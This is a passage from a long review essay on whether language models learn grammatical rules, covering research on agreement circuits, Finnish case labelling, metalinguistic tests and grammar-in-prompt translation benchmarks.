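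They also infer that models must memorise more complicated grammar, since the models have no strict rule even for this small and regular system. Research on grammatical number gives reason to doubt this inference.

### A circuit for English agreement

A model that has read *the keys to the cabinet* should continue with *are*. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of pythia-1b that produce this behaviour. Pythia-1b is an open model whose developers published copies of it from many stages of training.

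Their measure, *G*, is the logarithm of the probability of the verb that fits the original sentence divided by the probability of the other verb, averaged over many sentences. For the original sentences it was 3.48, so the correct verb was typically about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. For versions with the number of the subject reversed, it was −3.48. They then tested a set of components in two ways:

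necessity = (G original − G with the components averaged out) / G original

sufficiency = (G original − G with the components swapped) / (G original − G reversed)

In the first test, they replaced the components' activations with their average over many sentences, which removes the information about number. In the second, they used the activations from the sentence with the other subject, so the model processed *the key* with the activations from *the keys*.

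The final set has 18 neurons, the single units of a network, and one attention head, a component that copies information from one word to another. Ten neurons process the subject, the head carries its number to the position where the verb will come, and the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb there. Averaging these components out lowered *G* to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Swapping them lowered it to −2.29, a sufficiency of 83%, and made the wrong verb about ten times as probable as the right one.

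A probe could not have shown this, because it reads the activations without changing them. Yao and colleagues also found that one direction among the head's 256 dimensions accounted for nearly all of its effect on agreement. Changing the other 255 made almost no difference.

They found the components using only sentences like *the key to the cabinet*, and then tested them on others.

| Kind of sentence | Necessity | Sufficiency |
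|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase after the subject (used to find the circuit) | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause about the subject, as in *the dog that saw the cats* | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause with its own subject, as in *the dog that the cats saw* | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The same few components therefore convey number in sentences with quite different structures, as one would expect of a reusable grammatical variable. They also worked with new nouns and verbs. But Yao and colleagues selected some of the components by hand, and the circuit failed on sentences with an added adverb. The circuit is also incomplete, because a second attention head carries part of the signal.

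The circuit developed slowly, although Pythia-1b already chose the right verb in 99% of the test pairs after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. Its accuracy was 95% at the end. During that time, a different attention head became the main contributor. The number of neurons needed at the subject to produce half the effect fell from 42 at step 8,000 to 21 at step 18,000, but was back at 41 at step 50,000. Ten training runs of a smaller model mostly showed the same shift towards fewer neurons. Behavioural tests would not have revealed any of this, since the scores hardly changed.

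### A marked plural

Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, studied the same kind of agreement with sparse autoencoders. These networks translate a model's activations into a short list of active features, chosen from thousands, with the aim that each feature has one meaning. Solinsky and Pakhomov worked mainly on Pythia-70m, a much smaller relative of pythia-1b, and repeated part of the work on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b.

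Solinsky and Pakhomov found many features that are strong on plural nouns and weak on singular ones, and almost none with the opposite pattern. When they gave such a feature on *men* the value it has on *man*, the model shifted towards singular verbs. In sentences with a relative clause, changing the strongest feature in Pythia-70m this way closed 64% of the gap between plural and singular behaviour. The reverse change, from singular to plural, closed only 21%. They conclude that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default, as linguists have argued people do. Llama's features also marked the plural but did not show the same imbalance.

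Pythia-70m's representation of the plural depends partly on what nouns mean, whereas a grammatical rule for plurals would not. One feature is strongest on people, such as *women* and *farmers*, another on objects, such as *lamps* and *screws*, and a third on words from art and religion. In the two larger models, one feature had the strongest effect in all three types of sentence tested, which suggests a more general representation of the plural. However, Solinsky and Pakhomov warn that their autoencoders probably split some features that belong together.

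Their work also shows that a component's effect when it is manipulated can differ from its role in ordinary sentences. Setting one feature to a high value reliably made plural verbs more probable. But in ordinary sentences of the type they tested, that feature did not vary with the number of the subject, so the model could not have been using it for agreement there. Other features did vary with the number of nouns but had no effect on the verb, so a probe could have found number in features that play no part in choosing the verb.

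To make verbs agree, the model must combine a general number signal with memory of individual verbs. Its vocabulary lists *go* and *goes* as unrelated tokens, so it has to learn each such pair separately. The main plural-verb feature raises the probability of hundreds of plural verbs at once, including French *sont* and Italian *hanno*, but it does not work equally well for all verbs. After *The dogs that the cat sees*, Pythia-70m gave the wrong *shoots* a probability of 0.00007 and the correct *shoot* 0.00005. Such errors were common among improbable verbs and absent among probable ones. A general feature linked more strongly to some verbs than to others would produce the frequency effects found in the tests of rare forms.

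The circuits also explain some of the agreement errors that nearby nouns cause. In Pythia-70m, information about a plural subject spreads to all the words that follow it. In *The boys that the mother*, the next verb should agree with *mother*, but the plural signal from *boys* is also present there and favours a plural verb. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed this signal, the model's preference for the singular verb grew.

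For English number, small models do seem to resemble larger ones. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) examined six models, from GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) to Qwen2.5 (32 billion). It traced number agreement to a single direction in the activations, and moving the activations along that direction could reverse the verb's number. Some prompts had scrambled word order, as in *There key near the boxes*, to make the noun's position less helpful.

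English number is easier to study than German articles. It has two values, and hundreds of verbs mark it, so researchers can separate the plural from any particular word. The German study swapped only articles, which makes it hard to tell a category from its form. Its results are therefore weak evidence that models lack a reusable variable for German case, while the English results are fairly strong evidence that they have one for number.

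### Number and case in Finnish

Finnish nouns can mark number, case and owner, so a further question is whether each has its own representation. Some evidence comes from word embeddings made with fastText, which gives every word form a fixed vector based on how it is used. If number and case were independent, adding a plural part and an inessive part to the vector for "house" would give the vector for *taloissa* ("in the houses").

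Researchers tried this for the 2,000 most frequent Finnish nouns and their inflected forms, using a collection of 84 million words. Simple addition was 76% accurate. Accuracy rose to 89% when they let the effect of number vary by case and interact with possessive suffixes. Some of the remaining errors were harmless, because 7.5% of them arose where Finnish has more than one correct form and 16.5% confused nouns with very similar meanings.

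Adding the vectors for its parts therefore gives most, but not all, of the vector for a plural in the inessive. FastText vectors reflect meaning and use as well as grammar, and they come from a much simpler program than a language model. Like a probe, they show what information text contains about number and case, but not how a language model uses it.

An experiment on an open model could test this directly with the two cases that GPT-4-turbo confused. A researcher could run the model on *huoneettani* ("without my room"), replace some of its activations with those from *huonettani* (the partitive of "my room"), and find the components where this switches the answer from abessive to partitive. If replacing the activations of the same components also switched the answer for *talo*, for plurals and for nouns that are rare in the training data, the model would have a general representation of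 the abessive.

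## Naming a category and following a stated rule

Outsiders cannot inspect the internals of the strongest commercial models, so they have to rely on questions, which can test three different abilities. A Finn who says *talotta* for "without a house" uses a form correctly. One who says that *talotta* is in the abessive names its category. A foreigner who has just read that the singular abessive replaces the final *-n* of the genitive with *-tta*, and so turns *talon* into *talotta*, applies a stated rule.

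| Test | Ability it measures | What else affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two sentences, as with Georgian case | using a form | how predictable the other words are |
| Completing a sentence, as with Berko's *wugs* | using a form | copying an unfamiliar stem |
| Writing a form for a list of categories, as in the Arabic test | using a form, and understanding the category names | how familiar the names are |
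| Labelling a form, as in the Finnish test | naming its category | the answer format |
| Answering questions about a whole language | naming its properties | how much linguists have written about the language |
| Translating with a grammar in the prompt | applying a stated rule | the length of the grammar |

Even within the first ability there are differences, since most models in the Greek test recognised many more forms than they could write.

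### Must a speaker know the word "abessive"?

In *Speaking of Language*, Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026) point out that people speak mostly from implicit knowledge, without metalanguage (language about language). In their example, five-year-olds can form the regular plurals of nouns, but they don't know the word *noun* and presumably lack the concept too. Similarly, fluent Finns who have forgotten the case names would fail the 2024 test, but they would not mistake "without my room" for "my room".

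Moisio and colleagues assume that a model that has grammatical rules in the way people do could answer explicit questions about them as well as people can. This assumption is false for speakers in general, but it is more plausible for people who know the grammatical terms, such as teachers of Finnish.

That is a fair comparison for GPT-4-turbo, which could inflect a word in every case and name each case. It labelled nearly all the words in *-nne* correctly, whereas an adult who had forgotten the term would fail on every word in the category.

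A model might treat *huoneettani* as "without my room" whenever it reads the word in a text, and go wrong only when it has to name the case. A test that asks only for case names cannot distinguish this from misreading the ending. Testers could ask for the case of each word and, in a separate conversation, for its translation. A wrong case name with the right translation would indicate a problem with naming. If the model also translated *huoneettani* as "my room", it would probably have misread the ending.

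A model can also name a grammatical category without being able to use it. The small networks that beat GPT-4-turbo at labelling could not produce Finnish at all, so a good labelling score is weak evidence that a model can use the language.

Models' explicit answers also depend on how the question is asked. Schneider and Anastasopoulos describe a 2024 experiment in which models judged the grammar of sentences in English, German, Russian, Ukrainian and Korean. The testers varied the language of the question independently of the language of the sentence, and the models' behaviour depended heavily on the language of the question. The grammatical rules for a sentence don't change with the language of the question, so some of the models' errors had nothing to do with those rules.

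### Questions about 2,660 languages

*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (Arčon, Klemen and colleagues, 2026) tests explicit knowledge much more broadly. It uses the *World Atlas of Language Structures*, a database in which linguists have recorded 192 features across 2,660 languages. It turns each feature into a multiple-choice question, such as whether a language has one word for "hand" and "arm" or two. The models had to pick an option without explaining their choice.

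GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 36.7% of the questions correctly, Llama 3.3 70B answered 26.5%, and Gemma 3 27B answered 24.6%. All three did better than random guessing (23.4%) but worse than the majority-class baseline, which always chooses the most common answer to each question (53.9%).

An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and the first is right for 80 of 100 languages. Guessing gives 50%, and always choosing the first answer, as the baseline does, gives 80%. A model that has learned the answer for 30 languages and guesses on the other 70 gets 30 + 35 = 65%, which is below the baseline even though the model has learned some of the answers. The baseline also takes the most common answer from the answer key, which the models did not have.

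Arčon and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge about language is fragmentary and depends on how much data is available. The average is low largely because most languages in the database have little presence online. In a sample of 100 better-documented languages, GPT-4o got 67% right for Finnish and 70% for English, but only 25% for Maricopa, a Native American language of Arizona. Of the eight factors they compared, the size of a language's Wikipedia best predicted accuracy for all three models. One would expect this if the models answer from descriptions they have read.

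The English score is the most useful one for the question of rules, because GPT-4o writes English with hardly any errors of inflection yet missed three in ten questions about how English works. Some of these questions need technical knowledge, such as whether the language has an "average" or a "moderately large" number of consonants. Few native speakers could answer that, and their failure wouldn't show that they speak English by guesswork. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether models have grammatical rules, but it does show that a model's explicit knowledge, like a person's, can lag far behind its fluent use.

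The questions are also about whole languages. A model could correctly answer that Finnish has an abessive case and still mislabel *huoneettani*.

### What a rule in the prompt adds

When a model gets a Finnish form wrong, it may not have learned the rule, may have failed to connect the rule with the category label, or may be unable to apply it reliably. Stating the rule in the prompt removes the first possibility. If the model still fails, it has misunderstood the terms, overlooked the relevant line, or made a mistake applying the rule. Without a stated rule, an error could have any of these causes or reflect a lack of training examples.

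The 2024 prompt contained solved examples but no rules. Testers could add the rule that forms the abessive from the genitive. If a model then labelled *huoneettani* correctly, its earlier error probably came from not knowing the rule or not using it. If it still answered "partitive", it would be failing to carry out the steps, perhaps because of how its tokenizer splits the word.

Success with a stated rule shows that a model can follow a rule, but not that it uses one when it writes Finnish. A model that fails may still have rules for the languages it learned from text, just as a Finn who inflects Finnish nouns perfectly may do badly on the exercises in a Basque grammar.

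### Invented languages with ergative case

Taguchi and Sproat (2025), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, tested whether models can follow descriptions of invented grammars. They wrote eight grammars loosely based on real languages, such as Turkish and Mizo, and a ninth, which they called "hard", that combines rare features. For each grammar, a model had to convert 45 English sentences step by step, with a separate prompt for each feature, such as word order or case.

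The models did not have to invent words. They wrote English dictionary forms with tags for the grammar. In the hard language, the correct version of *The children played in the park* is:

DEF-ABS-PLUR-child DEF-LOC-SING-park RECPAST-3PLABS-IND-play

Here DEF means definite, LOC is the locative case for places, and RECPAST is the recent past. ABS is the absolutive, the case that an ergative system uses for objects and for the subjects of verbs without an object. *Played* has no object in this sentence, so *child* must be absolutive.

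In a second version of the test, the models could revise their answers after seeing a summary of the grammar and four solved sentences. Each error rate in the table is the average of one rate for word order and one for grammatical tags. A rate can exceed 100 because a bad answer may need more corrections than the right answer has words.

| Grammar | Case system | Gemini 2.5 Pro, steps only | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with revision | GPT-5, steps only | GPT-5, with revision |
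|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all nine | – | 54 | 15 | 46 | 35 |
| Turkish-like | nominative and accusative, with suffixes | 70 | 26 | 65 | 68 |
| Mizo-like | ergative, with separate words | 47 | 5 | 70 | 20 |
| "Hard" | ergative, with prefixes | 148 | 31 | 38 | 59 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the six models, and with revision it made few errors in the ergative language modelled on Mizo. It made far more in the Turkish-like language, whose case system and word order are more common. The Turkish-like grammar uses suffixes to mark case, number, tense and other information, while the Mizo-like grammar marks much less. The amount of marking therefore seems to have mattered more than the rarity of the case system, although each result comes from a single run.

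GPT-5's score of 38 on the hard language is misleading. Its answers contained hardly any of the right dictionary words, and it returned nothing for the sentence about the children. With revision it correctly made *child* absolutive, but it put the verb first instead of last and gave *park* the instrumental case. The published settings for this language list the instrumental as the case for such nouns, so GPT-5 may have followed an instruction that the answer key doesn't reflect.

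Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, made a more revealing error. After revision, it gave *child* the ergative, which would be right if the verb had an object. A model relying on the cue "subjects take the ergative" would be expected to make this mistake. Flash had been given a description of the case system, so the lack of one cannot explain the error.

Revision cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate by almost three quarters, although the earlier steps had already covered the grammar. The improvement may have come from the solved sentences, the summary, or the chance to correct a draft. Taguchi and Sproat did not test these separately, so it's unclear how much came from better rule-following and how much from imitating the examples.

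### Translating with nothing but a grammar

*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) avoided this problem by leaving out the examples. Models received a formal grammar that defines two languages at once, and a sentence to translate from one into the other. Each rule has one half for each language. For example, a rule could state that a verb phrase is "verb, object" in English and "object, verb" in Japanese. Other rules pair words, such as *open* with *akemasu*. Applying the rules turns *I open the box* into *watashi wa hako wo akemasu*.

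The experiments used only invented words, so the languages could not have appeared in the models' training data. An answer counted as correct only if the whole sentence matched. The table shows how accuracy changed with the number of rules when the verb had to move to the end of the sentence. Most of the rules were word pairs.

| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 97% | 98% |
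| 837 | 91% | 58% |
| 4,037 | 75% | 8% |
| 8,037 | 49% | 1% |

The exact figures depend on the grammars generated. In another experiment with the same word orders and 8,026 rules, GPT-5 scored 21% instead of 49%. But scores consistently fall as the grammars get larger.

Most of GPT-5's errors involved vocabulary. It chose the wrong word from the list, left words untranslated or omitted them, but rarely got only the order wrong. It did about equally well whether the target language put the object after the verb, before it, or at the start of the sentence. So GPT-5 could apply word-order rules but had trouble finding the right entry among thousands.

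The smallest model of the family, GPT-5-nano, had the opposite problem. With 46 rules and the same word order in both languages, it translated 89% of the sentences correctly. When the verb had to move to the end, it got only 12% right, although 80% of its answers contained exactly the right words. It could look words up but usually failed to apply a reordering rule stated in the prompt. If the prompt had not included the rule, a tester could not have distinguished this failure from ignorance of the language.

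Petty and colleagues also varied agreement, the marking of the subject's person and number on the verb. In one pair of invented languages, *na lam* ("I" and a verb) becomes *ni tor*. If both languages mark agreement, *na lammi* becomes *ni torik*. These are GPT-5's scores:

| Agreement on the verb | 25 rules | 1,000 rules | 10,000 rules | Sentences of about 5 words | Sentences of about 33 words |
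|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In neither language | 99.6% | 97% | 73% | 95% | 87% |
| Only in the source | 40% | 31% | 36% | 57% | 18% |
| In both | 45% | 38% | 33% | 53% | 22% |
| Only in the target | 41% | 39% | 25% | 49% | 18% |

GPT-5's low scores on verb agreement are doubtful evidence that it cannot handle verb endings when given the rules. When only the source language marked agreement, the translation had no endings to get wrong, yet GPT-5 still failed on 60% of the sentences with the smallest grammar. When only the target marked it, the researchers accepted any person and number, so wrong endings cannot explain those failures. Accuracy was also poor with 25 rules and not much worse with 10,000, unlike in the size experiment. This suggests a systematic cause, such as GPT-5 misreading how these grammars represent agreement, or a mismatch between the grammar and the answer key. The lower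 scores on longer sentences fit either explanation, because longer sentences have more verbs.

The researchers report almost the same agreement scores for GPT-5-mini as for GPT-5, including 68% when the grammar had 10,000 rules and no agreement. The heading on the GPT-5-mini table is probably wrong, because that model had fallen to 1% with fewer rules in the size experiment. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both date from 2025, and newer models may handle long grammars better.

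### Choosing among look-alikes with a grammar at hand

In *LINGGYM*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used real languages and linguists' written explanations of them. They took 19,612 example sentences from grammars of 18 little-studied languages, removed one word from each, and gave models four options for the missing word. Of the three wrong options, one shared part of its form with the right answer, as *walking* does with *walked*, one was close to it in meaning, and one came at random from the same chapter.

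The models first received only the sentence. The researchers then added glosses (word-by-word notes on meaning and grammar), then the relevant explanation from the grammar, and finally an English translation. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Information in the prompt | DeepSeek-R1 32B | OpenAI o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 40% | 42% |
| + glosses | 48% | 46% |
| + explanation from the grammar | 66% | 57% |
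| + English translation | 81% | 74% |

The explanation clearly helped, which suggests that the models could connect a description in words with a sentence. But the translation often revealed the missing word's meaning, so a model can do well on this test by matching meanings without following the grammar. The translation helped some models more than the explanation did. Gemma 3 12B scored 44% with the sentence alone, 56% with the explanation added, and 69% with the translation added instead.

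The errors of DeepSeek-R1, the best model, fit this description. For a sentence in Moloko (a language of Cameroon) meaning "I see my three goats that you gave to me", it chose the form for "give to you" instead of the one for "give to me". For an Ulwa word meaning "also", it chose *maweka* instead of *moweka*, which has the same meaning and differs in one vowel.

One error concerned case in Komnzo, a language of Papua New Guinea. A sentence meaning "Do it here" or "with the tools here" required *zane=me*, where *=me* marks the instrumental, the case for the thing one uses, but DeepSeek-R1 chose the bare *zane*. The prompt included the grammar's explanation, but the option's gloss showed the instrumental only as INS, and the prompt did not spell out such abbreviations. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model treated them as meaningless symbols and guessed among similar forms. If so, DeepSeek-R1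 failed before it could apply the rule, because it did not recognise the name of the case.

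## Where the evidence is weakest

Moisio and colleagues based their conclusion about Finnish on one kind of question, four models and an assumed human score. Some of these choices lowered GPT-4-turbo's score and others raised it. Better test items would not solve the harder problem of inferring how a model works from its errors. Some linguists also doubt that strict rules are the right standard for language models, or even for people.

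### No Finns took the test

Moisio and colleagues concluded that GPT-4-turbo fell short of "human-level systematic generalisation" without giving their test of possessive suffixes to any Finnish speakers. They considered it obvious that Finnish speakers would score 100%. This assumption doesn't affect GPT-4-turbo's score, but it makes the gap between the model and people as large as possible.

For the suffixes, the assumption is probably close to the truth, because a literate adult could spot the two-letter cue in the examples. Case is less certain. A Finn would have to remember names such as *translatiivi*, and would sometimes meet a form that Omorfi had built wrongly. Inflected words also cost Finnish readers some effort. Lehtonen, Varjokallio and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical models of morphology predict eye-tracking measures during visual word recognition*, cite several experiments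 in which readers were slower and made more errors on inflected words than on comparable words without endings. (Kurimo is an author of both studies.)

People inflect invented words much less accurately than real ones. In *Literacy-related differences in morphological knowledge* (2023), Dąbrowska, Pascual and colleagues tested 47 Spanish women, most over 60, on 24 invented verbs. An experimenter explained what each verb meant, used it in the present and the past, and began a sentence for the woman to complete. For example, after *tarríamos* ("we used to cover"), the right form for "Diego" was *tarría*. The 14 women who had learned to read as children gave the expected form only half the time. They nearly always got person and number right, but often chose the wrong tense or the ending of another class of verbs. In an earlier experiment the paper cites, Spanish-speaking adults correctly inflected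 98% of real verbs and 66% of invented ones.

Adults vary similarly in their use of case endings. *The Scope of Usage-Based Theory* describes an experiment in which adults put invented nouns into the Polish dative, whose endings are highly predictable from a noun's gender. Scores ranged from 29% to 100%, and adults with larger vocabularies did better.

The Spanish and Polish speakers had to produce forms of invented words, so their results don't predict how a Finn would label real ones. But they are a reason to measure human accuracy instead of assuming it is perfect. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns against "anthropofabulation", which means judging non-humans by an inflated idea of human ability. One form of it is to expect near-perfect accuracy from a model while dismissing people's errors as slips.

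Moisio and colleagues could reply that they don't need to compare the model with Finnish speakers, because they can compare it with a rule such as the two-letter check. This is a good reply, but it shows only that GPT-4-turbo did worse than a perfect rule, and leaves open whether it did worse than Finnish speakers.

### Faulty words, double labels and one prompt

Moisio and colleagues found six faulty forms in their check, which implies, with 95% confidence, that Omorfi got 28 to 128 of the 2,000 test words wrong (1.4% to 6.4%). Faulty words lower a model's score, but not enough to explain the result. If GPT-4-turbo labelled 1,600 words correctly and got every faulty word wrong, its accuracy on the well-formed words would be 81% to 85%, so it would still have mislabelled at least one in seven.

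Words with several correct labels, such as *taloni*, instead raise the score slightly, because a guess is more likely to be correct. In the confusion matrices for Llama2 and Poro, the number of words counted as singular varies from 921 to 964, so at least 43 of the 2,000 words can be either singular or plural. Moisio and colleagues had little choice but to accept every correct label, since a word without a sentence gives no grounds for preferring one.

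The sample's bias towards rare, regular nouns helped the models, but the unfamiliar stems probably hurt them. Sampling the cases evenly also lowered the score compared with ordinary text. If GPT-4-turbo had mislabelled half of the abessives, it would have lost about five percentage points on the test, where they make up a tenth of the words, but only a twentieth of a point in running Finnish, where they make up 0.1%. Moisio and colleagues can fairly reply that a rule should work equally well for every case. Their score is a reasonable measure of whether GPT-4-turbo had learned the whole system, but a poor guide to how often it makes mistakes in ordinary text.

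The prompt probably lowered the score too. Moisio and colleagues tried only a few phrasings and expected that a better one would help, especially when the prompt included one example or none. The effect could be large, given how much GPT-4o's scores on verb forms varied between Uitti's four prompts. The wording was the same for every word, so it alone cannot explain why abessives in particular became partitives. But an awkward prompt may lower accuracy most on words that a model already tends to get wrong.

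Testing only four models in one language limits how far the scores generalise, but does not affect the scores themselves. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the study probably overstates the errors of current ones. Moisio and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot be certain about other models or languages. Later work on Arabic gives their general point some support, since GPT-5.4 was also less accurate on rare forms.

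### Errors do not rule out a rule

Linguists distinguish competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. Native Danish speakers often write a verb's infinitive where they need the present tense, or the reverse. *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* counts 181 such errors in a collection of native writing. They are more common with pairs like *køre* and *kører* ("drive"), which sound the same, than with *rejse* and *rejser* ("travel"), which do not. Danes distinguish *rejse* from *rejser* in speech, so they know the grammatical distinction. Confusing similar forms therefore does not prove that the underlying grammar is missing.

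*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, without any reference to human knowledge. It describes three kinds of obstacle that can hide a model's competence.

A test can make demands on a model beyond the grammar it is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments by Hu and Frank, who asked models which of *Every child has studied* and *Every child have studied* is better English. Models often did better when the researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave the two sentences. In the Finnish test, the extra demand was naming the case, and the way a tokenizer splits the word may have added another.

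A second obstacle is too little computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as the researcher allows. It had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because "the ___ were too big". After a few rounds it preferred *jars*, but after more it preferred the correct answer, *glow sticks*. GPT-4-turbo had to answer the Finnish questions immediately.

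The third is interference, in which a good mechanism competes with a worse one. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. The network developed a general method, but its accuracy on new sums stayed low until further training removed the answers it had memorised. Likewise, GPT-4-turbo could have had a working procedure for the abessive that was sometimes overridden by a strong association between *-tta* and the partitive.

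*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) rejects this defence for current models. People struggle with sentences like *The rat the cat the dog chased bit died*, and the usual explanation is limited working memory, because the difficulty grows with each added clause. According to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or memory would change a language model's behaviour on such sentences. That is plausible for a model that reads a sentence once and assigns it a probability, since the amount of computation is fixed, but less plausible for models that can reason before they answer. In the M-GATE test, GPT-5.5's judgements of Finnish sentences were worse than chance without reasoning and clearly better than chance with it.

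An obstacle that nobody has tested is still only a possible excuse. It becomes evidence when removing it makes the errors disappear.

### Errors from frequency and errors without a rule

Moisio and colleagues suggested that the partitive's frequency contributed to the abessive errors, but frequency is difficult to isolate because common forms usually have other advantages. The partitive, for example, is usually shorter than the abessive as well as more common. *Disentangling Effects of Input Frequency and Morphophonological Complexity on Children's Acquisition* discusses a similar problem in Spanish. When two children got the person of a verb wrong, they mostly used the third person singular, as in *tú come* for *tú comes* ("you eat"). That form is the most frequent, but it could also be a grammatical default that children fall back on.

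Researchers can separate such factors if they control what a model reads. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, did so for BERT and English subject-verb agreement. They compared three accounts:

- BERT applies a perfect rule, so word frequency makes no difference.
- BERT remembers which words occur together and has no notion of singular or plural.
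- BERT has the rule but sometimes misjudges whether a particular word is singular or plural.

One study trained BERT on Wikipedia and had it choose between verb forms such as *add* and *adds*, both in real sentences and in grammatical but meaningless ones. The table shows the error rates for subject-verb pairs that had occurred together in training and for those that had not, with two simple strategies for comparison.

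| Strategy | Real sentences, pair seen | Real sentences, pair unseen | Nonsense, pair seen | Nonsense, pair unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more common verb form | 39% | 39% | 50% | 50% |
| Choose the form seen more often with this subject | 23% | 50% | 41% | 50% |
| BERT | 3% | 9% | 16% | 18% |

BERT did only slightly worse on new word pairs, so memorizing pairs cannot explain its success. But it also made errors that a perfect rule would prevent. To find out why, Wei and colleagues removed 60 verbs from the training text, put them back a chosen number of times, and trained a new copy of BERT for each setting.

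In one series, the singular and plural of each verb were equally common, each occurring between one and 10,000 times. BERT made fewer errors as the verbs became more common. A probe of BERT's activations also did poorly at distinguishing the singular and plural forms of the rarest verbs. Most of BERT's errors were of this kind, as the third account predicts. BERT needed between 10 and 100 examples to learn the number of a verb.

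In the other series, one form of each verb was up to a hundred times as common as the other. As the imbalance grew, BERT more often chose the common form where the grammar required the rare one, although the probe could still identify the number of the rare form. Wei and colleagues could not tell whether frequency overrode a rule BERT had learned or BERT had no rule for these verbs. BERT dates from 2018, and the 2026 work on pythia-1b has since found components that carry number across many kinds of sentence. The ambiguity remains, though, and it applies directly to the rare abessive and the common partitive.

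### Correct answers and the tests that would decide

Correct answers are just as hard to interpret, because a good heuristic almost always gives the same answer as the rule. Suppose that a cue and a rule give different labels for 2% of words. A model that uses only the cue will score 98%, and a random sample of 100 words will contain about two on which the cue and the rule disagree. Adding more random words makes the score more precise but no more informative about which one the model uses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that a single test can neither establish a capacity nor prove its absence.

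It helps to test models on items that are nearly right. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes such a test for artificial languages, in which a model must distinguish strings that belong to the language from those that don't, including some that differ only by a small edit. The paper compares models to two foreign learners who speak equally well but make different mistakes, which reveal their linguistic backgrounds. In Finnish, a natural language, *huonettani* and *huoneettani* similarly differ by one letter.

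The table applies this reasoning to GPT-4-turbo's abessive errors. It lists what a tester should find if a model has a rule but occasionally slips, has a rule that frequency sometimes overrides, or has only a cue.

| What the tester does | Rule with occasional slips | Rule that frequency overrides | Cue without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare abessives that resemble partitives (*huoneettani*) with ones that do not (*talottani*) | Equal accuracy | More errors on the look-alikes | More errors on the look-alikes |
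| Repeat the same words with different prompts | Errors move to other words | Errors stay on the same words | Errors stay on the same words |
| Train a model on text in which the two cases are equally common | Little change | Most errors disappear | Look-alikes go wrong in both directions |
| Weaken the partitive signal inside the model | Little change | The correct label appears | The model guesses among similar cases |

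Anyone with access to a chatbot can compare types of noun and repeat the prompts, which would show whether the errors are random slips. Distinguishing an overridden rule from a mere cue requires changing the model or its training text, which outsiders cannot do with GPT-4-turbo. Solinsky and Pakhomov did something similar with English number. When they removed a misplaced plural signal, the model's preference for the correct singular verb grew. That result supports the interference explanation, but only for number and in a very small model. Moisio and colleagues ran none of these comparisons. They rejected a complete rule and called what remained "heuristics", without identifying any particular heuristic in GPT-4-turbo.

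### Do people follow strict rules?

Weissweiler and colleagues object to the standard itself, arguing that natural languages consist of constructions, which are learned pairings of a form with a function. A construction can be a word, an idiom or a pattern with open slots. Unlike strict rules, constructions are sensitive to frequency and resemblance, and their slots accept only some fillers. English *-er* attaches to most one-syllable adjectives whose meaning allows degrees, such as *calm* and *quick*, but not to *bent*. The two fillers in *X is the new Y* have to fit each other, so *50 is the new 40* works but *orange is the new oil* makes little sense.

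On this view, a model that departs from a strict rule may be behaving as human speakers do. Weissweiler and colleagues point to a dispute over one set of English sentences. Dentella and colleagues found that models agreed poorly with fixed labels of "grammatical" and "ungrammatical", but Hu and colleagues found that the models' graded preferences correlated strongly with people's judgements of the same sentences.

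Finnish readers also seem to rely on more than rules. Lehtonen and colleagues describe an experiment that compared reading times for Finnish words with the predictions of statistical programs. The best match came from combining a program that stores whole words with one that splits words at only some boundaries, leaving many inflectional endings attached to their stems. These results suggest that readers store some inflected forms whole.

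The best reply is that researchers can measure how far a pattern extends without deciding what to call it. They can divide a model's accuracy on unfamiliar words by its accuracy on familiar words of the same kind. A result near 1 means that the pattern extends freely to new words, and a result near 0 means that the model knows only the forms it has met. Three earlier results give very different ratios:

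| Who inflected the words | Familiar words | Unfamiliar words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Arabic roots and patterns | 97% (real roots) | 97% (invented roots) | 1.00 |
| ALLaM, the same task | 67% | 20% | 0.30 |
| Spanish-speaking adults, past tense | 98% (real verbs) | 66% (invented verbs) | 0.67 |

The Spanish and Arabic tasks differ, so the table cannot be used to rank people against models. It does show that the question of productivity still arises when grammar is described as constructions instead of rules. Weissweiler and colleagues allow for this, since they accept rule-like constructions as a limiting case. The Finnish abessive is a good candidate for such a construction, because grammars give one way to form it from the genitive and nearly any noun can take it.

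The theory of constructions also explains some errors better than others. A learner sensitive to similarity and frequency would be expected to label an abessive as a partitive, but resemblance cannot explain labelling *-nne* as singular. That error may come from trouble with naming, but the theory gives no reason to consider it more humanlike.

Weissweiler and colleagues also consider grammaticality largely mastered and recommend moving on to other kinds of understanding. Their claim of mastery fits English much better than Georgian or Lithuanian, and the 2026 results on difficult errors in 30 languages make it doubtful for the best commercial models as well.

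### Airplanes and birds

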